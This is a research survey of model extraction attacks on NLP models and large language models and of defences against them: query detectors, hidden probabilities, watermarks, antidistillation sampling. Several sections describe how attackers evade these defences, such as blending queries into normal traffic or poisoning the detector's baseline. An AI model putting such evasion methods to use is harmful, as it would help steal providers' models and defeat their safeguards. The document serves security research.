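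No finite test can prove that two models are equivalent. Jagielski and colleagues show that deciding whether two neural networks always give the same output is NP-hard in general, even with access to all the weights of both. (No known method for solving NP-hard problems stays fast as the problem grows.) They also construct networks that output zero on all but a tiny fraction of inputs, which ordinary testing would almost certainly miss. An agreement figure therefore holds only for the kind of input used to measure it.

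### Is the attacker's own data doing the work?

Shafran and colleagues raise a different objection to reports of successful extraction. They argue that the attacker's existing resources, above all data similar to the victim's training data, determine the outcome. An attack combines some amount of task data, some amount of other data and a rule for choosing queries. Published attacks often differ in all three, so a better score doesn't show that the rule is better.

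Shafran and colleagues are especially doubtful about attacks that need very few queries, such as Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues' extraction of an SST-2 model with about 2,000. Active learning also involves choosing what to label, and its best methods improve accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, by at most 7% when only 5% of the data have labels. Shafran and colleagues suspect that extraction seems to need fewer labels because the attackers start with good data. This is consistent with the SST-2 attack, whose queries were real test sentences, and with Birch and colleagues' copy of ChatGPT, which they trained on SQuAD's own passages and questions.

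This form of the objection doesn't explain the RANDOM and WIKI attacks. The WIKI attacker had no MNLI pairs and still trained a copy with 77.8% accuracy. Shafran and colleagues ask for more tests in which the attacker holds between 0% and 5% of the real data, and the RANDOM and WIKI attackers hold none. In their own MNLI experiments, most attacks without real data also did far better than guessing.

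An attacker without task data may still know a lot about the task. Here, the format rules encoded what real pairs look like, and the pretrained encoder supplied general knowledge of language. Copies were much worse when the two inputs in each pair were unrelated, or when the attacker used QANet, which has no pretrained encoder.

*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* recommends counting pretrained models as part of the attacker's knowledge, because the data they learned from may resemble the victim's. This resemblance is plausible for SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia, like much of BERT's pretraining text. A weaker form of the objection therefore still holds. The attacker doesn't need the victim's data but does need good substitutes for it, which may not exist for a specialised task.

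Shafran and colleagues also count an attack as successful only if copying the model costs less than building it. They estimate that labelling CIFAR-10's 60,000 images would cost $2,000 to $2,400. One attack on image classifiers needs 20 million synthetic queries, so it would save money only if each query cost less than $0.00012, roughly an eighth of the price Krishna and colleagues estimated for a text query.

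The nonsensical NLI attack does better on this test, because the attacker would get a worse model but for much less money. At the four cents per item that Shafran and colleagues quote for images, labels for all of MNLI would cost about $15,700, compared with $388 for the WIKI attack at 1x. Labels for a tenth of MNLI would cost about $1,570, and a model trained on that much real data reached 81.9%. These figures leave out the cost of writing the pairs, and labelling a pair of sentences may cost more than labelling an image.

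Their finding that a victim is merely a source of labels also has an exception. With 1% of CIFAR-10 and many random images, an attacker reached 26.4% accuracy from hard labels and 47.2% from soft ones. With 10% of the real data, soft labels added only 1.3 points. Soft labels were therefore much more useful than hard ones when the attacker had little else to learn from. The benefit was smaller on MNLI.

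### Which baselines a study needs

*I Stolenly Swear* examined 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found no single measure that all of them report. It recommends reporting the copy's accuracy, its agreement with the victim, and the victim's accuracy, all on the unchanged standard test set. It also sorts the attacks into 24 categories by what the attacker knows and considers comparisons fair only within a category. The largest category has at most 11 papers. Of the 47 papers, 29 don't report whether the copy started from pretrained weights, so readers can't tell whether it had that large advantage.

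For attacks on text pairs, the experiments above suggest several further comparisons:

- A model that gives the most common answer every time. This matters for BoolQ, where "yes" alone scores 62.1%.
- A model built on the attacker's encoder and trained on whatever real data the attacker has, with the true labels instead of the victim's answers.
- A second victim with a different seed, to show how much agreement comes from sharing a task and its training data.
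- A second copy trained on the same queries and answers, to show how much the result varies by chance.
- A copy trained on the same queries with answers from elsewhere, such as a simple word-matching rule. This would show what the victim's answers contribute.

Researchers should also look for overlap between the attacker's text and the victim's data. The WIKI attack on SQuAD is an obvious case to check, because both use text from Wikipedia and could include the same articles.

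### Whether attacks on the copy also work on the victim

A further way to test a copy is to prepare adversarial inputs on it and count how many also fool the victim. This is called transfer. Nizar and Kobren did this with SQuAD models and propose transfer as a possible stand-in for agreement. They adapted AddAny, an earlier attack by Jia and Liang that adds distracting words to the passage. The question stays the same, and the correct answer remains in the passage. The ordinary method works as follows:

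1. Add ten random words to the end of the passage.
2. Take one of these words at a time and try replacements from a list of common words and the question's own words. Keep the replacement that most lowers the copy's expected F1, which is the F1 of each possible answer weighted by the probability the copy assigns to it.
3. Stop when the copy's top answer has no word in common with the correct one, or after a fixed number of rounds.

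Step 2 requires the probabilities of many possible answers, which the attacker can read from the copy but not from the victim. One question asked which theatre was the best example of "Polish monumental theatre". The method added "theatre best monumental example was example theatre example land main" to the passage. The victim then answered "land main" instead of "Wojciech Bogusławski Theatre". All eight words before "land main" also occur in the question, which fits the evidence that SQuAD models match words.

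The ordinary method often fails to transfer because it stops too early. Suppose the copy gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.40 and the correct one 0.38. The search stops there, but a victim that gives the correct answer a slightly higher probability would still choose it. Nizar and Kobren's version continues until none of the copy's $k$ most probable answers shares a word with the correct one. By then the copy gives the correct answer a much lower probability than the wrong one, so small differences between the two models are less likely to make the victim answer correctly.

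They tested both methods on 1,000 questions, with BERT-base as both the victim and the copy. They compared both methods with AddSent, which rewrites the question as a misleading statement and needs no copy.

| Attack | Copy's F1 | Victim's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.9 |
| Ordinary method on the RANDOM copy | 3.7 | 76.1 |
| Ordinary method on the WIKI copy | 9.7 | 68.3 |
| AddSent, without a copy | – | 53.2 |
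| $k$-best method on the RANDOM copy | 3.6 | 52.2 |
| $k$-best method on the WIKI copy | 10.9 | 42.4 |
| $k$-best method on the WIKI copy, combined with AddSent | – | 31.9 |
| Ordinary method directly on the victim | – | 5.9 |

The ordinary and $k$-best methods look equally strong on the WIKI copy itself, but the $k$-best passages lower the victim's score by almost 26 points more. With the ordinary method, the attacker would have done better to skip extraction and use AddSent. The $k$-best method beats AddSent by 10.8 points with the WIKI copy, but by only one point with the RANDOM copy. The comparison somewhat favors AddSent, which tries several statements on the victim and counts the most damaging. With one statement chosen at random, the victim scored 56.5.

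The copy also exposed different weaknesses. Leaving aside 182 questions that the victim got wrong without any attack, the $k$-best passages spoiled 424 answers and AddSent spoiled 356, with 222 in common. So the copy led to 202 failures that AddSent missed. (Nizar and Kobren describe the failures as answers with an F1 of 0, but their averages fit only if they counted every answer that wasn't an exact match.)

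Passages prepared on the more accurate WIKI copy transferred better with both methods, as expected if transfer reflects closeness. But the choice of method changed the transfer score by 24 to 26 points, and the choice of copy by only 8 to 10. A transfer score is therefore of little use for judging a copy unless every study uses the same attack. *I Stolenly Swear* found no such standard for images. In the 12 papers it compared, the largest change allowed to an image ranged from 0.01 to 0.90, and larger changes transfer more easily.

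The experiment also lacks a comparison with a BERT-base model trained on SQuAD's human answers without access to the victim. If passages prepared on that model had worked equally well, their success would have come from weaknesses common to SQuAD models, and anyone with the dataset could have skipped extraction. Birch and colleagues' attack on ChatGPT leaves the same doubt. In the SQuAD experiment, using BERT-base for both the victim and the copy probably helped too, because attacks transfer better between models of the same design.

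### Choosing a measure for the purpose

Someone who wants a substitute for a paid service needs a copy that is accurate on the inputs their own users will send. Agreement with the victim doesn't matter for this purpose, and repeating its mistakes is a drawback. The relevant measures are the copy's cost and how its accuracy compares with that of models anyone can download.

A copy meant to imitate the victim, for instance to predict how a service will treat a particular input, should be judged by how often it agrees with the victim, corrected for accuracy and measured separately on inputs the victim gets wrong. Comparing labels may be too coarse for this. A victim that gives an answer a probability of 0.99 and a copy that gives it 0.51 return the same label despite very different confidence. The difference matters in membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a particular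 example was in the training data. Jagielski and colleagues note that this attack benefits from a copy that reproduces the victim's confidence, and that the test inputs should include unusual examples.

If the copy will be used to prepare adversarial inputs, the best measure is how often inputs made by a fixed attack on the copy also fool the victim, reported alongside the result of an attack that needs no copy. Agreement on ordinary questions is a poor guide because the attacker will send altered inputs, and the clothing classifiers agreed far less often on those.

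## Defences that detect extraction queries

An attacker can train a working copy of a model on strings of random words, but these look nothing like a customer's queries. A provider can use this difference by checking each query as it arrives, giving the model the option to return no answer, or comparing recent traffic with past traffic. These defences work well against random words but poorly against an attacker who sends real pairs.

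### A classifier for single queries

Krishna and colleagues trained a second model to tell real pairs from generated ones. They call it a membership classifier because it adapts membership inference from spotting training examples to spotting nonsense. The defence works as follows:

1. Label the victim's own training and validation pairs as real and WIKI pairs as fake.
2. Run each pair through the victim and record the last layer's vectors and the logits (the scores before softmax).
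3. Train the classifier on these numbers.
4. Run it on every incoming query. If it flags one, return a random answer instead of the victim's.

A random answer contains no information about the victim model, and unlike an error message, it doesn't reveal which queries the provider flagged. The provider would have to give the same random answer each time a query is repeated, or the attacker could find the flagged queries by sending every query twice.

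The table gives the classifier's accuracy with both inputs and with each alone. It saw no RANDOM pairs or shuffled real pairs in training.

| Victim's task | Classifier's input | WIKI | RANDOM | Shuffled real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Last layer and logits | 99.3% | 99.1% | 87.4% |
| MNLI | Last layer only | 99.2% | 99.1% | 88.9% |
| MNLI | Logits only | 90.7% | 91.2% | 82.3% |
| SQuAD | Last layer and logits | 98.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
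| SQuAD | Last layer only | 98.8% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| SQuAD | Logits only | 81.5% | 84.7% | 82.0% |

Nearly all of the detector's accuracy comes from the victim model's last-layer vectors. The victim computes its logits from those vectors, so adding the logits gives the detector no new information, and on shuffled MNLI pairs it lowered accuracy slightly. A detector that uses only the logits is much less accurate, especially on SQuAD, so a provider can't simply reject queries that get low-confidence predictions.

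Krishna and colleagues didn't train a copy on the defended victim's answers. The defence would almost certainly work against plain WIKI or RANDOM queries, because nearly all of the attacker's labels would be random.

### Why shuffled inference pairs are harder to spot

The classifier's 87.4% accuracy on the test with shuffled MNLI pairs could mean that it caught only about three quarters of the shuffled pairs. This would be the case if half of the test set consisted of real pairs, as in the WIKI test, and the classifier recognised nearly all of those.

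Krishna and colleagues don't explain the drop. One conjecture is that the classifier learned a shortcut. The two halves of a WIKI pair for MNLI are nearly identical, which is rare in real pairs, so a classifier could score well by labelling all such pairs fake. The halves of a RANDOM pair are also nearly identical, but shuffling a real pair doesn't make its halves so. On SQuAD, the obvious defect of a WIKI pair is its scrambled question, and shuffling gives a real question the same defect.

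Vocabulary may also contribute, because shuffled MNLI pairs keep MNLI's words while WIKI pairs use words from Wikipedia. SQuAD's passages also come from Wikipedia, so the classifier would have had to rely more on word order there.

A third possibility is that the victim's vectors contain little information about word order, which would fit Gupta and colleagues' results with scrambled MNLI pairs. But Pham and colleagues found similar insensitivity in models for a task derived from SQuAD, where the classifier worked well. Training the classifier on shuffled pairs would help settle the question. If its accuracy rose to 99%, that would show that the vectors contain the necessary information and that the original training examples caused the problem.

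### A victim that can decline to answer

Some models can reject extraction queries without a separate detector. Those trained on SQuAD 2.0, for example, can return "unanswerable". When Krishna and colleagues attacked such a BERT-large model, it gave this answer to 97.2% of RANDOM queries and 78.6% of WIKI queries. The copies were much worse than on SQuAD 1.1, where the copy trained on WIKI queries came within 4.5 F1 points of the victim.

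| Model | F1 on unanswerable questions | F1 on answerable questions | F1 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 78.8 | 82.1 | 80.4 |
| RANDOM copy | 70.9 | 26.6 | 48.8 |
| WIKI copy | 61.1 | 67.6 | 64.3 |

On an unanswerable question, a model scores 100 for declining to answer and 0 for anything else. Judging by the overall scores, about half of the test questions were unanswerable, so a model that always declined would score about 50. The RANDOM copy scored slightly lower. The WIKI copy did learn to find answers, but scored 14.5 points below the victim on answerable questions.

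Nizar and Kobren's WIKI copy of their own SQuAD 2.0 victim scored even lower, at 57.9 F1, possibly because of a smaller encoder. They don't report the victim's accuracy, so we can't tell how much accuracy the copy lost.

The weakness of this defence is that the attacker can see every refusal. As Krishna and colleagues point out, the attacker can discard the unanswerable queries or keep only a few of them. Neither study tested this. Only 21.4% of WIKI queries return a span, so collecting 87,599 spans, the 1x budget for SQuAD 1.1, would take about 409,000 queries. At the rates behind the earlier $115 estimate, that would cost roughly $550, which is still affordable. Collecting the same number of spans with RANDOM would take over three million queries and cost more than $4,000.

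Refusals might help the attacker choose good training data. Krishna and colleagues found that training on pairs on which several victim models agreed produced better copies. Queries that the victim answers may likewise be closer to real SQuAD data, though this is untested. An attacker who discarded every refusal would also end up with a copy that answers every query.

### Honest users and real pairs

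The classifier's accuracy figures are a poor guide to how often it would raise false alarms in practice, because all the real pairs came from the victim's own dataset. A customer who types keywords, writes poor English or asks about an unfamiliar field might send queries that look more like an attacker's than those pairs do. That customer would receive a random answer without warning.

When attacks are rare, even a classifier with a low error rate can flag more honest queries than attack queries. If an attacker generates one query in a thousand and the classifier mislabels 0.7% of both attack and honest queries, about seven out of eight flagged queries come from honest users.

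Krishna and colleagues accept that a provider shouldn't flag valid queries for being unusual. They recommend the classifier only for tasks where attackers can't easily collect real inputs, such as inference, question answering and translation for languages with little data. The difficulty of constructing pairs helps the defender as long as real pairs are scarce. But anyone can download MNLI and SQuAD, and the algebraic attack on the last layer needs only about 1,500 pairs.

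An attacker without real pairs could look for nonsense queries that the classifier accepts as real. The classifier was trained on only one kind of nonsense, and Krishna and colleagues expect that adaptive attackers could fool it, though they didn't test such an attack. The results on shuffled MNLI pairs suggest that fooling it needn't be difficult.

### Watching the traffic instead of single queries

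*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu et al., 2026) describes a detector that compares a window of 1,500 recent queries with a record of normal traffic, instead of judging each query individually. It uses only the text of the queries and needs no examples of attacks.

1. A public sentence encoder turns each query into a vector.
2. The detector draws 1,500 past queries at random and measures how far their vectors differ, as a group, from those in the window. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
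3. It repeats this with 20 random batches and averages the results.
4. It raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold, set beforehand by comparing batches of normal traffic with each other 1,000 times and taking the 95th percentile.

If $x$ and $x'$ are different queries in the window, $y$ and $y'$ are different past queries, and a bar means the average over all such pairs, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} + \overline{k(y,y')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

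The function $k$ is close to 1 for nearby vectors and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. When both groups come from the same source, queries resemble the other group as much as their own, so the result is about zero. Many unusual queries in the window shrink the last term and raise the result.

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on fourteen combinations of an attack and a type of normal traffic. It caught every window containing only extraction queries and raised false alarms on 0.3% of normal windows. The threshold was the 95th percentile of single comparisons, which would ordinarily produce about 5% false alarms. The rate was lower because the detector averaged 20 comparisons per window, and an average fluctuates less than a single comparison. With one comparison per window, the rate was 5.3%.

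Attackers can hide their queries among those of honest users, so the researchers also tested mixed traffic. The detector still flagged every window in which extraction queries made up a quarter of the traffic, 93.7% of windows when they made up a tenth, and 59.0% when they made up a twentieth. A rival method based on each query's distance from the centre of normal traffic flagged 70.5% of windows at a twentieth, but it also raised false alarms on 14.2% of normal windows. PRADA, an older detector designed for image services, failed to separate attackers from honest users in its original form, flagging 49.0% of attackers and 51.6% of honest users.

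The detector needs many queries at once to work well. In a test on five of the combinations, when attackers sent a twentieth of the traffic, it caught 74.4% of windows of 1,500 queries but only 1.2% of windows of 100.

### How it does on paired inputs

Half of the combinations involve paired tasks. The table shows how often the detector caught mixed windows in each of them.

| Normal traffic | Attack | Caught at 5% extraction queries | Caught at 10% |
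|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | RANDOM | 65.3% | 100% |
| MNLI | WIKI | 11.3% | 100% |
| SQuAD | RANDOM | 86.0% | 100% |
| SQuAD | WIKI | 4.0% | 60.7% |
| BoolQ | RANDOM | 90.7% | 100% |
| BoolQ | WIKI | 4.0% | 51.3% |
| SQuAD questions | Model Leeching | 100% | 100% |

On every task, WIKI queries produce the better copy and are also harder to detect. Liu and colleagues attribute the low detection figures to queries that resemble normal inputs in meaning. The resemblance is especially close for SQuAD and BoolQ, because both WIKI queries and real ones contain an intact Wikipedia paragraph. The question distinguishes a WIKI query from a real one, but it probably has little influence on a vector that summarises the whole text.

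The detector may have scored perfectly against Model Leeching because it reacted to the attack's prompt template. The hostile queries were SQuAD prompts wrapped in that template, while the normal traffic consisted of bare SQuAD questions. Honest developers use templates too, so such a detector could also flag their queries.

A classifier trained on the attack's queries could do much better than the traffic detector on hard cases, such as a window with 75 WIKI queries among 1,425 real SQuAD pairs, which the detector almost always missed. If Krishna and colleagues' classifier mislabels about 1.2% of each kind, it would flag around 91 queries in this window, compared with 18 in a clean one. Counting flags over a window would therefore reveal the attack even though single flags are unreliable. However, the provider would need to know roughly what the attacker's queries look like, which Liu and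 colleagues' method does not require.

Combining evidence across windows would also help the provider, though Liu and colleagues mention this without testing it. At 75 queries per window, the 1x attack on SQuAD would take about 1,170 windows. With a 4% chance of detection in each, the provider could expect about 47 alarms, compared with three or four over the same number of windows at the average false-alarm rate. An alarm identifies only a window, so the provider would still have to work out which accounts were responsible.

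### Attackers who adapt to the traffic detector

Liu and colleagues tested evasion only on SST-2, a single-input task. They altered *MeaeQ*, the attack designed for small query budgets, to prioritise queries that resemble normal traffic. In the more successful version, detection fell from 84% to 70% when attack queries made up a twentieth of the traffic, but the copy's accuracy also fell, from 76.4% to 67.4%. They note that stronger attackers could choose from more queries or paraphrase them. On paired tasks, a WIKI attacker may not need to adapt, because the detector rarely caught small amounts of WIKI traffic.

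An attacker can also weaken the detector by sending extraction queries while the record of normal traffic is being collected. When these queries made up 1% of the record, the detection rate for windows containing 5% extraction queries fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they made up 10% of the record, the detector missed every window with the same share of extraction queries, because these windows matched the record, and it raised false alarms on 93.9% of clean windows.

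The method also tests only whether traffic differs from normal, so it could mistake a new customer with a large batch of legal documents for an attacker. Six of the seven paired combinations used a single research dataset as normal traffic, and the seventh used questions from one, so the low false alarm rate may not hold for a service with varied customers. Liu and colleagues warn that normal traffic changes over time and can make the threshold outdated.

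Real queries remain the hardest to detect. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, whose lead author also led the detector study, reports a test of the same method. It flagged every batch of queries from QEDKS, which builds its questions from templates and follow-ups, but no batch drawn from a pool of ready-made prompts, mostly from real chats. The exact rates are unreliable because each batch contained only 50 queries and only four clean batches were available to measure false alarms.

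The result for ready-made prompts matches the mathematics, because if an attacker's queries come from the same distribution as everyone else's, no comparison of distributions can flag them more often than it flags ordinary users' queries. To match that distribution on a paired task, an attacker would need realistic pairs from the victim's domain, which used to be hard to get without the dataset. A language model can now write them, and neither Krishna and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested their detectors on such pairs.

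## Defences that alter or mark the answers

A provider that cannot tell an attacker's queries from a customer's can still change the answers that both receive. It can leave out the probabilities, plant a few wrong answers that later identify a copy, or make all its answers less useful for training. Such a defence is only worth having if it harms the copy much more than it harms honest customers.

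### Hiding the probabilities

The simplest change is to return hard labels only. Krishna and colleagues repeated their WIKI attacks at the 1x budget under this restriction.

| Task | Accuracy, full probabilities | Accuracy, hard labels | Agreement, full probabilities | Agreement, hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.4% | 91.3% | 94.9% | 94.2% |
| MNLI | 77.8% | 77.1% | 82.2% | 80.9% |
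| BoolQ | 66.8% | 66.0% | 72.5% | 73.0% |

The copies lost less than a point of accuracy on every task, and agreement on BoolQ rose slightly, possibly by chance. One likely reason is that the victim is often so confident, even about nonsensical pairs, that the probabilities add little to the label. For SQuAD there were no probabilities to hide, since the attacker had only received the answer span.

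Hiding probabilities does little against an attacker who trains a copy on WIKI pairs. It does more against the algebraic attack, which needs probabilities to set up its equations. This protection matters most to an owner who froze a public encoder and trained only the last layer, because the algebraic attack copied fine-tuned MNLI models poorly anyway. Hiding probabilities also deprives honest customers of confidence scores, which they may use to decide which answers to check by hand.

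### Planting a few wrong answers

Watermarking leaves nearly all answers alone and aims to identify a copy afterwards. It relies on the ability of neural networks to memorise arbitrary examples, including wrong ones. Krishna and colleagues tested this version:

1. Choose 0.1% of incoming queries at random and return a wrong answer to each.
2. Store those queries with their wrong answers.
3. When a suspect model appears, send it the stored queries.
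4. Count how often it returns the planted answer. A copy trained on the planted answers should return many of them, while a model from elsewhere has no reason to.

For NLI, the provider shuffles the three probabilities until a different label has the highest one. If the victim gives entailment 0.7, neutral 0.2 and contradiction 0.1, the customer might receive 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. For SQuAD, the provider returns a single word whose F1 overlap with the real answer is below 0.2. This word nearly always comes from outside the real answer, because a word taken from an answer of $n$ words scores $2/(n+1)$, which is below 0.2 only if the answer has at least ten words.

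The team trained copies on marked and unmarked answers to WIKI queries. An epoch is one pass through the training data. The last two columns cover only the marked queries.

| Task | Training answers | Epochs | Score on real test data | Match with planted answers | Match with victim's real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Unmarked | 3 | 77.8% | 2.8% | 94.4% |
| MNLI | Marked | 3 | 77.3% | 52.8% | 35.4% |
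| MNLI | Marked | 10 | 76.8% | 87.2% | 7.9% |
| SQuAD | Unmarked | 3 | 86.2 F1 | 0.2 F1 | 96.7 F1 |
| SQuAD | Marked | 3 | 86.3 F1 | 16.9 F1 | 28.0 F1 |
| SQuAD | Marked | 10 | 84.8 F1 | 76.3 F1 | 4.1 F1 |

The MNLI watermark is clear after three epochs. It also works when the provider hides the probabilities, so a provider can combine the two defences. In that case, the match rate is 55.1% after three epochs and 94.6% after ten.

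On SQuAD, the signal is weak after three epochs, when the copy's answers exactly matched the planted ones on five of about 87 marked questions (5.7%). After ten epochs, they matched on about 65 (74.7%). However, the attacker decides how long to train and has no reason to train for ten epochs, because the longer training lowered the copy's score by half a point on MNLI and 1.5 F1 on SQuAD.

Even five matches might be suspicious, because an unrelated SQuAD model would seldom return a particular odd word. Coincidences are more common in NLI, which has only three labels. The unmarked copy in the table matched only 2.8% of the planted labels, but it had learned the victim's normal answers to those pairs. An unrelated model would sometimes disagree with the victim on a nonsensical pair, and about half of those disagreements would match the planted label. If it disagreed on 40% of pairs, it would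 match about 20% of the planted labels. A match rate of 52.8% over about 390 pairs would still be well above that, but the provider would need to test several unrelated models before accusing anyone.

The experiment also makes the provider's task easier by testing each copy only on marked queries from its own training data. A real provider would have planted wrong answers in its replies to all its customers, and would have to check the stored queries account by account, since a copy can only have memorised the ones its owner sent.

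Watermarking doesn't prevent extraction, and it is useless if the attacker keeps the copy private, because the provider then can't query it. Krishna and colleagues also expect that an attacker who anticipates a watermark could weaken it, for instance by training the copy further on other data, though they didn't test this. Watermarking also gives honest customers one wrong answer in every thousand, which they can't recognise as wrong. On MNLI, the wrong label may come with 99% confidence.

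### Changing the text of long answers

Research in 2026 has concentrated on large language models, whose answers give a provider much more to alter. None of the four evaluations below tests NLI, questions about a passage, or search ranking, and their results may not carry over well to these tasks because many of the defences need a long answer. For example, a provider can reword a page of reasoning without changing its conclusion, but not a label such as "entailment" or an exact answer span.

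In *DistillGuard*, published in March, Jiang (2026) compared nine versions of three basic defences: a second model paraphrased the answers, the victim replaced some of them with plausible wrong ones, or the provider withheld part of the text. The victim was Qwen3-14B, and the copy started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions. Jiang collected the victim's answers to 10,000 prompts about mathematics, programming and general tasks, applied each defence to the same answers, and trained a new copy each time.

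The table shows the strongest version of each defence at both length limits. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems, HumanEval+ contains programming problems, and MT-Bench contains conversations that another model grades from 1 to 10. The last column gives the relative fall in the victim's own scores, averaged over the three tests, as a measure of how much the defence worsens the answers honest customers receive.

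| Defence | Copy, MATH-500 | Copy, HumanEval+ | Copy, MT-Bench | Victim's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Strongest paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| At most 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| At most 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |

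Removing the reasoning was the only defence that had a large effect, and only on mathematics. In the other 26 combinations of a defence and a test, the copy kept at least 93% of the score it reached without a defence. Many of the smaller differences are probably noise. For example, the apparent improvement from 91.5% to 93.9% on HumanEval+ is a difference of four problems out of 164.

Planting wrong answers was a particularly poor trade-off. Replacing 30% of answers lowered the victim's mathematics score by 23.5% in relative terms, while the copy lost 1.2 percentage points.

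The one success is hard to interpret. Removing the reasoning reduced the victim's own accuracy on MATH-500 from 78.4% to 12.6%, but deleting the working from a finished solution shouldn't change its final answer. If the procedure also lost or spoiled many final answers, the copy may have done badly partly because it learned from wrong answers, and not only because the reasoning was missing.

The main results also omit the copy's scores before training. A defence can only remove what the copy gained from the victim's answers, so if this capable starting model gained little, even a good defence would seem to do almost nothing. Jiang acknowledges that the victim and copy came from the same model family, which may have made copying easier, and that the attacker did not try to adapt to the defence.

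### When the attacker does a little more

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai et al., 2026) examined one defence, antidistillation sampling, under different assumptions about the attacker. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from a probability distribution. Antidistillation sampling uses a small stand-in for the attacker's model to estimate which tokens would make the text worse training material, and shifts the distribution towards them. A stronger shift does more damage to the copy, but also to the victim's own answers.

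In the defence's original evaluation, the copy's accuracy fell by about 40% when the victim's fell by 20%. The attacker in that evaluation asked each question once and trained on the raw answers. In their June paper, Libon and colleagues used the same models and the same 5,231 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They considered only settings where the victim still solved at least 70% of the problems.

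An attacker can be described by the query budget, the data budget (the number of different prompts the attacker has) and the interface (what the API accepts and returns).

Small changes to these assumptions reversed the result. Cleaning up obvious defects in the collected text, which requires no extra queries, raised the copies' accuracy well above that in the original evaluation. At the stronger defence settings, the original copies had been less accurate than a model not trained on the victim's answers, but cleaning the text made them more accurate than that model again. With twice as many queries as prompts, copies nearly matched those trained on undefended answers at the three weakest settings. Using one extra input option, which some providers offer and others have removed, raised accuracy by about five percentage points.

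It is reasonable to assume that the attacker can send extra queries, because honest customers who need correct answers also have to ask again when the defence makes more answers wrong. Libon and colleagues therefore gave the attacker as many queries as such a customer would need on average, and the copies recovered almost completely at the stronger settings. A provider can't easily limit attackers to fewer queries than these customers need, and strengthening the defence raises that number.

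The distinction between query and data budgets also applies to attacks on paired inputs. Real pairs are scarce, so an attacker who relies on them has a small data budget. The WIKI and RANDOM generators remove that limit by producing as many new pairs as the attacker needs. But the attackers in the antidistillation experiments repeated questions that the victim had got wrong, which isn't possible with nonsensical pairs because they have no correct answer to compare against.

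In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues argue that evaluations also stop too early. Companies that train reasoning models usually follow imitation with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and is trained to make its successful attempts more likely. The paper tested copies before and after reinforcement learning on three sets of mathematics problems.

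The first test again used antidistillation sampling, at strengths that lowered the victim's performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three reduced the copy's accuracy right after imitation. After reinforcement learning, the copies from the two milder settings almost caught up with an undefended copy and did better than a model trained only with reinforcement learning. Only the strongest setting caused lasting damage, and it made the victim's answers nearly useless to everyone. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would be too much for a provider to accept.

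The second test examined a defence that providers of leading models already use, which is to hide the full reasoning and show a summary with the final answer. The answer stays intact, so customers mainly lose the chance to inspect the reasoning in detail. The team trained copies on reasoning that another model had reconstructed from the summaries and answers. In an experiment with open models, these copies were at first worse than copies trained on the full reasoning, but about equal after reinforcement learning. The result was similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. For Gemini Flash 3.6, the team had no full reasoning to compare with.

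The copies had at most three billion parameters, probably far fewer than a company would use. The main comparison for summaries also leaves out GSM8K, the easiest of the three datasets, where training on reconstructed reasoning sometimes made the copy forget more. Paired tasks have a further limit, because this kind of reinforcement learning needs problems whose answers the attacker can check. An attacker with labelled pairs could check answers for NLI, but could also train on the labels directly and skip the extraction.

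### Ten defences in one benchmark

The October benchmark *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* covers three defences that detect queries, three that alter answers, three that mark answers and one that examines finished models. In the tests of the last seven defences, the victim was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the copy started as Qwen2.5-7B, and the attacker sent 1,000 queries.

Three defences alter the answers, namely antidistillation sampling, DOGe (which retrains part of the victim) and Trace Rewriting (which rewrites each finished answer). The benchmark tested them against three attacks. SeqKD trains the copy directly on the victim's answers to ready-made prompts. SODA then trains the copy to prefer the victim's answers to its own. QEDKS builds its queries from templates and follow-up questions. The table gives the copy's average accuracy on six tests.

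| Attack | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.6% | 57.3% |
| SODA | 57.7% | 58.3% | 57.5% | 57.1% |
| QEDKS | 63.3% | 59.8% | 63.8% | 62.6% |

The clearest effect was on QEDKS, whose copy scored 3.5 points lower under antidistillation sampling. The copy's BERTScore, which measures its similarity to the victim's replies, also fell from 0.142 to −0.074. DOGe slightly raised both scores.

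The small effects on the other two attacks are weak evidence that the defences fail. Without any defence, the SeqKD and SODA copies had BERTScores of −0.019 and 0.043, about what unrelated texts would score, so the defences had hardly any imitation to prevent. QEDKS trained for two passes instead of one, with a learning rate ten times that of SeqKD. The difference between the attacks may come from how much each one changed the copy, regardless of the defence.

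The three marking methods bias the victim's choice of words according to a secret key, then test the copy for traces of that bias. They performed poorly. One method, Radioactivity, reports a p-value, the probability of a signal at least as strong if the copy had learned no mark. The p-value was 0.000000025 for the QEDKS copy trained on marked answers and 0.000000026 for the copy trained on unmarked answers. Both are low enough to indicate a watermark, so the test would have falsely detected one in the second copy. The signals from the other two methods were close to zero with or without marking.

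These marks may also have been weak because the copies were trained so briefly. Krishna and colleagues' watermark became much stronger with more epochs, while the benchmark's copies trained on only 1,000 answers, once or twice. The benchmark also tested whether an attacker could remove a mark by rewriting the answers before training. Rewriting brought the Radioactivity score closer to that of an unmarked copy, but it also made the copy's replies less like the victim's. The marked copy's p-value was already 0.309 before rewriting, so there was no convincing signal to remove.

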